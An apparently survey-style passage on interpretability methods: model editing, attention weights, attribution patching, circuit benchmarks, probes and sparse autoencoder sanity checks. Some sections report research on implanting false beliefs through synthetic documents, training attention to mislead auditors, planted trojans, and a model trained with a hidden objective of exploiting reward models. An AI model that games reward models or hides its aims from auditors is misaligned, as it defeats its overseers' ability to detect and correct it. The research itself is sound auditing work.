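In the two-number example, suppose we want to protect the overlapping key, (0.6, 0.8). Edits can then use only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore AlphaEdit's penalty for large changes, the edited layer computes (a + 2.5b, 4a − b). The Space Needle still gets (1, 4), and the protected key keeps its value of (2.6, 1.6). But the key (0, 1), which ROME left alone, changes from (1, 2) to (2.5, −1) because we didn't protect it. If we protected it as well, no direction would be left for the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room for edits, though still a limited amount.

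After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edited CounterFact statements and 94.2% on paraphrases, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Its score on similar subjects was 67.9%, down from 89.5% before editing, so the mathematical guarantee for the sampled keys didn't protect everything else. AlphaEdit's advantage on edited statements was much smaller on GPT-J, where MEMIT already scored 98.6%. These scores count an edit as successful if the new answer is merely more likely than the old one, a more lenient test than Yang and colleagues used.

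Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of the original results. One exception was a measure of whether longer texts agreed with the edited fact. For Llama 3 8B, they got 3.44 instead of 32.40 and couldn't find out why. When they extended the editing to 10,000 facts, performance was stable for the first 3,000 edits, as in the original paper, but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also damaged the model's general abilities and made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Suresh and Hariharan attribute uneven results on newer models partly to differences in architecture.

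### Editing compared with training on documents

A model might repeat a new fact without using it for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether Llama 3.3 70B treated 24 false facts the way it treats things it learned in training. One fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The team compared three ways of introducing them:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective.
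- **AlphaEdit.** They broke a detailed account of each fact into short statements and edited those into the weights.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** They had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that assumed the fact was true, then trained the model on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers asked the edited models to do tasks that depended only indirectly on the edited fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit did poorly on these tasks and often introduced one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting worked well until the researchers told the model to question what it had learned or had another model argue against the fact. Training on documents usually worked in all of these situations, even when a reasoning model reasoned for longer.

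Document training was also less reliable for absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers introduced 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the document-trained facts about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

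The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for short statements, not detailed stories. It also used far less text than the third method, which used 80,000 documents. But getting a model to act on a new fact requires more than changing a completion, and the method that achieved this most often did not involve finding where the old fact was in the model.

### What researchers kept

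ROME remains useful for studying models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to a language model that isn't a transformer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one pattern that ROME leaves in the weights to identify the edited layers.

Activation patching, the central operation in causal tracing, predates the work on facts and is used much more widely. Meng and colleagues credit Jesse Vig and colleagues, who in 2020 used causal mediation analysis to find neurons that contributed to a language model's gender bias. This analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through a chosen component from the rest. Also in 2020, Atticus Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between inputs to test whether a network's internal steps matched those of a simpler procedure. This grew into work on causal abstraction, which Saphra and Wiegreffe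 describe as the theory that a simpler causal model can faithfully summarise a more detailed one.

Researchers have since extended patching. Path patching measures the effect of one component on another along a single route, and Guo and colleagues used it to find the lookup layers for CounterFact. Automated circuit discovery repeats patching to find the components that matter for a task, and gradient approximations reduce the computation needed.

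The corrupted run has also changed. Noise produces an input unlike anything the model saw in training, so restoring a state may help the model cope with the noise as well as supply the fact. Meng and colleagues found similar results with different kinds of noise. But Hase and colleagues found the clearest link between tracing and editing when they added noise to the editing task too, which suggests that tracing partly measures how a model handles noisy inputs.

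A common alternative is to swap in another ordinary subject, as Huang and colleagues did when they copied activations between prompts about different years. To study the Space Needle, a researcher could use "The Eiffel Tower is in downtown" as the second prompt and measure how far each patch moves the answer from "Paris" to "Seattle". This pair can reveal states that distinguish Seattle from Paris, but not states that lead the model to name a city, because those are the same in both runs. The choice of prompt therefore matters much as the choice of baseline does in integrated gradients.

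## Attention maps and gradient attribution inside language models

Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component it tests, so researchers often use faster methods to decide which components to study. Attention maps and gradients are two such methods, although critics had attacked both as explanations of which words or pixels mattered.

### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

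A model with attention combines information from different words by taking a weighted average. It calculates a relevance score for each word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result is

Σ αₜhₜ

where hₜ is the model's vector for word t and αₜ is its weight. The weights come with every prediction and look like importance scores, so researchers often drew them as heatmaps over a text and took the darkest words to be the reasons for the output.

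In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mainly using LSTMs that read a text in both directions. They argued that if the weights do explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not consistently change the model's output. The average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews but only about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. The researchers then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the prediction was the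 same. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output for this review by 0.006.

This can happen because an LSTM's vector for one word also carries information about the words around it. Suppose each vector is a single number, negative for negative sentiment. If the LSTM has spread the sentiment of "waste" across the sentence, the values for "waste" and "was" might both be −4, and any weights that add up to 1 give an average of −4. If each value reflected only its own word, "waste" might be −4 and "was" 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would then give −3.6, and swapping them would give −0.4. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement with gradients, about 0.65 for film reviews, in a simpler model that processed each word separately.

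Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and inserted them into an already trained model. A typical film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding such weights doesn't show that any model would learn to produce them.

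Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded on all four datasets they tried, with no real loss of accuracy, although the weights usually couldn't differ as much as in the earlier search. They also checked whether the models needed attention at all, since we learn little from finding alternative weights for a model that doesn't. When they forced a model to give every word the same weight, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

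Their most informative test put the attention weights into a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights. It scored 0.700 with weights from a model trained to have different attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On a medical dataset about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

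These results show that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but not that a heatmap of them is a faithful explanation. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that developers can train a model to put little attention on words it isn't supposed to use, which could mislead an auditor about whether it uses them. Attention is easier to manipulate on some tasks than on others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

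### Induction heads

A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention weights. Researchers who study circuits still use these patterns as clues to where a head gets its information, then intervene on the head to test the guess.

The best-known example is the induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes this as a circuit of two heads. When the model first processes "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer records that the previous word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head uses that record to attend to "Lovelace" and copies it into the prediction.

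*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scored every attention head by how strongly it attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Removing the top-scoring 1% or 3% of heads reduced the model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt much more than removing the same number of random heads.

Removing a head stops everything it does, so this result alone doesn't show that the attention pattern matters. The researchers then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention from the current token to the token that had followed its earlier occurrence. Performance fell about as much as when they removed the heads, or more. Changing the attention often made no difference to the output in Jain and Wallace's experiments, but it did here, which is good evidence that the pattern shows something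 the model uses.

Interventions can also show how heads depend on one another. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied sequences in which the correct next token depended on a hidden context. Turning off the heads that carried information about this context made the model's predictions less accurate and made the induction heads attend to the wrong tokens more often. Turning off random heads reduced accuracy much less.

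### Attribution patching

It is often practical to patch every attention head in a model, but not every neuron. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each would need its own run. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

Take two prompts, one that gives Barcelona as the city and asks for its country, and another that does the same for Beijing. Let a be a component's activation for the first prompt, a′ its activation for the second, and m(a) the model's score for "Spain" minus its score for "China". Patching measures m(a′) − m(a). Over a small enough distance, any smooth function is close to a straight line whose slope is its gradient, so

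m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Running the model once on each prompt provides the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component.

In the two-pixel network, swapping the pixels lowers the edge neuron from 1 to 0 and leaves the brightness neuron at 3. The gradients of the score with respect to these neurons are 2 and 1, so attribution patching estimates effects of (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 and (3 − 3) × 1 = 0. Both estimates are exact because only fixed weights lie between the neurons and the score.

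This is gradient times input applied inside the network. If a is a pixel and its replacement a′ is black, then a′ = 0 and the estimate is −a × ∂m/∂a. Gradient times input has the opposite sign because it measures the pixel's contribution to the output rather than the change from replacing it.

Attribution patching also has the same problem with saturation. Take the earlier example, min(a, 1), with an activation of 0 for one prompt and 2 for the other. The output rises by 1, but the estimate depends on where we calculate the gradient:

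| Where we calculate the gradient | Gradient | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| At a = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| At a = 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged along the path from 0 to 2 | ½ | 1 |

The last row is integrated gradients, with one prompt's activation as the baseline for the other.

Poor estimates can still be useful for finding circuits, because they only need to rank the important edges (connections between components) above the others. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges. It beat earlier automated methods that used real patching, with much less computation. Yet the estimates fit the true effects poorly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as the true effects.

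### Components that the estimate misses

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, suggests using attribution patching as a filter. A researcher ranks components by their estimated effects, then patches the top ones to measure their real effects. This exposes overestimates but misses important components whose estimates are close to zero. The study found two common causes of such misses.

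One problem for gradient attribution is saturated attention. If a head already gives almost all its weight to one token, small changes to its inputs barely affect the softmax, so the gradient is close to zero, even though swapping in an input from another prompt could shift its attention to another token. The solution is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network.

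The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the neuron looks a tenth as important as it is. To catch such cases, the researchers run the backward pass once for each layer, leaving out the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

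The researchers call attribution patching with both changes AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, unmodified attribution patching needed less compute than any of the alternatives to find the most important components, and the changes reduced the number it missed. The researchers also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect they might have missed. They are less confident about using gradients for whole layers, because swapping a whole layer is a bigger change, and suggest ordinary patching there.

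### Averaged gradients and relevance propagation

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined attribution patching for edges with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It takes several times as long as attribution patching alone because it needs gradients at several points between the two prompts. Researchers now use it to study a range of behaviours. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for example, uses it to look for the circuit that makes models overstate their confidence in their answers.

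Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, get better estimates from a single backward pass. They replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Binder and colleagues had defended in the dispute over saliency maps. LRP's rules for transformers treat parts of the calculation as constants:

- **Activation functions.** SiLU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. The rule keeps this factor fixed. If we apply the same idea to min(a, 1) at a = 2, the output is half the input, so the coefficient is ½. The estimate for moving from 2 to 0 is then −1, which is correct. But for moving from 2 to 1, it is −½, although the output doesn't change.
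- **Normalization.** Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. Doubling all the activations before this step doesn't change the result, so their gradient times input adds up to about zero, as if they had contributed nothing. The rule treats the scaling factor as fixed.
- **Multiplication.** If a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, gradient times input gives each number a score of 6, for a total of 12. The rule halves both scores so that they add up to the real output, 6.

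To test RelP, the researchers used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They estimated the effect of swapping the two names and calculated the correlation with real patching over 100 pairs of prompts. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
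|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The improvement for GPT-2's MLP layers is very large, but RelP was much less accurate for Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the test. Nanda had already recommended holding the scaling factor constant in attribution patching, so some of the gain may not require the rest of LRP. Users also have to choose suitable rules for each architecture. In a search for circuits of sparse autoencoder features, RelP still matched integrated gradients with ten steps, and it needed only as much compute as ordinary attribution patching. Arora and colleagues later used RelP to find their circuits of neurons.

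Other researchers have tried to correct the gradient itself. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out a problem with softmax. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when one falls, others rise. If the other tokens carry the same information, the output hardly changes and the gradient nearly disappears, even for a token that matters. This resembles the "waste" and "was" example, and means gradients can miss the same kind of redundancy that made attention weights misleading.

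*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If m(a) = a² and a goes from 1 to 2, the gradient alone predicts a rise of 2, and the curvature term adds the missing 1. The term wouldn't help with min(a, 1), which has zero curvature on both sides of its kink.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components, measure how wrong attribution patching's estimates were for them, and use those errors to adjust the remaining estimates. On single prompts, this reduced the error by up to 26% compared with using the same compute to patch the components with the largest estimates. When they averaged effects over many prompts about facts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%. They tested the single-prompt version on models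 with up to 32 billion parameters.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Close agreement with patching doesn't guarantee a good circuit, because patching one component at a time can't show what happens when many change together. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore tested the circuits themselves, using four models and four tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

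For each method, they built circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt and calculated the circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. One of the benchmark's scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across all sizes, so lower is better:

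| Method | Cost | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of edges | One run per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| Attribution patching of edges | A few passes | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | About 5 times as much | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
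| EAP-IG, path between activations | About 5 times as much for each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with a path between inputs did best on average across the benchmark, but ordinary attribution patching was often close and sometimes better. Choosing whole components instead of edges scored much worse, between 0.18 and 0.69.

Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time don't always predict the effect of removing many edges. In a small model they trained to contain a known circuit, real patching identified the circuit's edges worse than random guessing did, while the best version of EAP-IG did well. So the true patching effects, which attribution patching estimates, aren't always the best guide to a circuit.

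A later competition on the same benchmark produced further gains. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one successful entry averaged the scores from several methods. Another removed edges whose scores were positive for some examples and negative for others. That worked well on most tasks but badly on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 0.45.

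The benchmark also compared ways of finding a concept, such as the answer the model is about to give, in a layer's activations. Directions trained to find the concept generally worked best, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the layer's ordinary coordinates.

All these circuit scores depend on the second prompt. Replacing "Mary" with a random name, for instance, tests something different from swapping "Mary" and "John". Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this choice in *Beyond Patching*. They calculate gradients for several paraphrases of the same prompt and look for directions the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, this performed at least about as well as attribution patching for edges. But it still needs a measure of the correct output, and researchers must write paraphrases that have the same meaning.

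### Attribution graphs

Gradient times input is exact when everything after the component is linear, as in the two-pixel network. Some researchers therefore make the model more linear instead of improving the estimate. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserts sparse modules into GPT-2 Small so that tracing effects requires no approximation.

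Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, from March 2025, applies a similar idea to a larger model. It replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the layers' outputs using a small number of active features. As rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*, it also fixes the attention weights and the scaling factors at their values for the prompt under study. One feature's direct effect on another is then

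contribution = activation × weight

where the weight combines all the direct paths between the two features. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. An attribution graph draws the features as points and these contributions as lines between them.

The arithmetic is exact for the replacement model, but the transcoder only approximates the original MLP layers. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* adds the approximation errors to the graph as separate points. It also lets users change a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

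Another limitation is that, with the attention weights fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Texas" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Texas". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by breaking a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens, and adding these to the graph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also looks for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token, but in the original model, without a transcoder or patching.

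## Tests built for older methods and applied to newer ones

In the randomization tests of 2018, researchers scrambled a network's weights to see whether its saliency maps changed. Researchers have since run similar checks on probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and adapted other tests from that period to language models.

### Control tasks for probes

If a probe can read a word's part of speech from a model's activations with 97% accuracy, the model seems to represent grammar. But the activations also reveal which word is present, and a probe with enough weights can simply memorize that "cat" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could memorize. They gave every word a random label from the same 45 parts of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Knowing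 grammar is no help with this control task. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

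The largest probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but memorized far more, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first but more selective (31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that success with random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this with a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests had suggested the opposite. A probe can memorize a label for "cat" only if the activations identify the word, so the model contributes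 to the control score too. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the probe, which penalizes a probe that needs more complexity or more data to reach the same accuracy.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, from November 2026, trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

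### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomization test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while others had random embeddings too. As a further control, they fed a trained model new random noise in place of a token's vector each time the token appeared.

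Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens were ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The random networks scored somewhat lower than the trained ones in the smallest models.

A random network can produce readable features because its input is still text. If the word "papers" always enters as the same vector, it produces a consistent pattern in the activations, even after random layers, which an SAE can find. Many features from the random networks responded to a single word, such as "papers", "small" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as expected if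 features became more abstract, but not in random networks. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

So the SAEs did find something different in trained networks, but the usual scores didn't reflect it. A good average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. The result may not hold for every kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

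### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder's weights or the decoder's directions fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values.

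This third version came close to ordinary SAEs on all four standard measures. In one comparison, it explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. In another, descriptions of its features predicted their activity with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. It also did about as well at editing one attribute of a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing the others.

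However, the third version is less random than it sounds. A direction made of 0.8 times the random starting vector and 0.6 times a learned vector at right angles to it satisfies the limit. Its cosine similarity to the learned vector is 0.6, while that of a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is typically about 0.02. These features could therefore still learn a lot during training, so their success doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

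The stricter versions are more informative. With fully random decoder directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variation, and its editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. Those two measures can therefore distinguish random directions from learned ones. But the single best feature for detecting a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, scored 0.70 in both the random and ordinary versions. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

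Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, although real features are correlated in ways that this experiment left out. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

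### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and the standard analysis didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. In its example, a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

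The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on B randomized networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about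 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than random ones.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. For example, words like "terrible" reveal a review's sentiment, and random layers don't erase them. The test measures what the trained layers add, so it suits claims about what a model has learned to compute, but not claims about what someone could read from its activations.

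Comparing an explanation against random networks also can't catch every false explanation. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly and would easily beat a random baseline, yet it leaves out half of the mechanism. Setting B to 1 when X is 0 exposes the mistake in the circuit with only A, because the real network then outputs 1 and the circuit predicts 0. In a large model, researchers usually don't know in advance which intervention will distinguish the candidate circuits.

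### Removing what matters and training again

A weakness of occlusion tests of saliency maps is that hiding pixels produces images unlike any in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, so most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from its unfamiliarity with such images.

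Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore includes retraining:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with removing the same number of random pixels. A good map should lower accuracy more.

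On three large datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level. SmoothGrad did no better than random removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that calculates their variance, did far better than random removal.

Retraining solves one problem but creates others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network isn't the one the map was meant to explain. It may use information that the original ignored, and if two features carry the same information, removing one has little effect. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also learn from where pixels are missing. For example, it might recognize a bird from the shape of the gap.

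The shape of the removed area also affects ROAR scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds, either at random or as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither choice used information about a classifier, yet accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. Blurring a saliency map makes the removed area more compact, and it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring can't add information about the network, so a better score doesn't prove that a map is more faithful. The same bias may partly explain why the two SmoothGrad variants scored well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

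A similar problem affects a common test of directions in language models. Researchers train a probe, remove its direction from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at a task. If it doesn't, they conclude that the model didn't need the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after the removal, a step that resembles retraining in ROAR. In every case tested, the new probe was about as accurate as the original, so the information was still there.

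For example, suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no answer twice, as (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero disables the probe, but a new probe can still read the answer from the second. If the rest of the model uses only the first number, performance collapses even though the answer is still available. If it uses only the second, performance doesn't change, even though the model depends on the answer.

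Jiang therefore used a 2020 technique that keeps removing directions until no linear probe can beat chance, and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. The experiments used small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In two pretrained models, removing all the information linear probes could read reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to the intact model, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Some of these representations had looked unimportant when Jiang removed only one direction. This test can still miss information that a model stores in a form linear probes can't read.

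### Planted faults

Researchers can also build a fault into a model and see whether an explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on artificial signals in the training data. They tested saliency maps, concept-based explanations and methods that find influential training examples. All three types of method were ineffective when users didn't know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a normal model relied on the signal.

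Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in image classifiers, which make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. A perfect heatmap would mark only the trigger. They scored 16 attribution methods by the average difference between each method's heatmaps and this ideal. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one, a simple method from 2013, consistently beat a blank heatmap.

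A map can score worse than a blank map and still show people where the trigger is. If the trigger covers 4% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that marks the whole trigger at full strength but gives every other pixel a faint score of 0.05 has an error of 0.048, although anyone looking at it would see the trigger. The result shows that the maps were imprecise, but they may still have been useful to people.

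Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and didn't find the objective. SAEs were useful, but the teams also used other tools, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Outside auditors often wouldn't have access to the training data.

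### Helping people and beating simple methods

An explanation should help people predict what a model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five explanation methods, including LIME, by having participants predict a model's outputs on text and tabular data with and without explanations. They found clear evidence only that LIME helped with tabular data and that a method based on typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped.

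Researchers more often test newer tools by whether they do a practical job better than something simpler. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes did better, particularly on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. SAEs also often did no better than simple baselines in AxBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. But the comparison with probes doesn't test whether SAEs can reveal something nobody had thought to look for.

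### How often researchers run these checks

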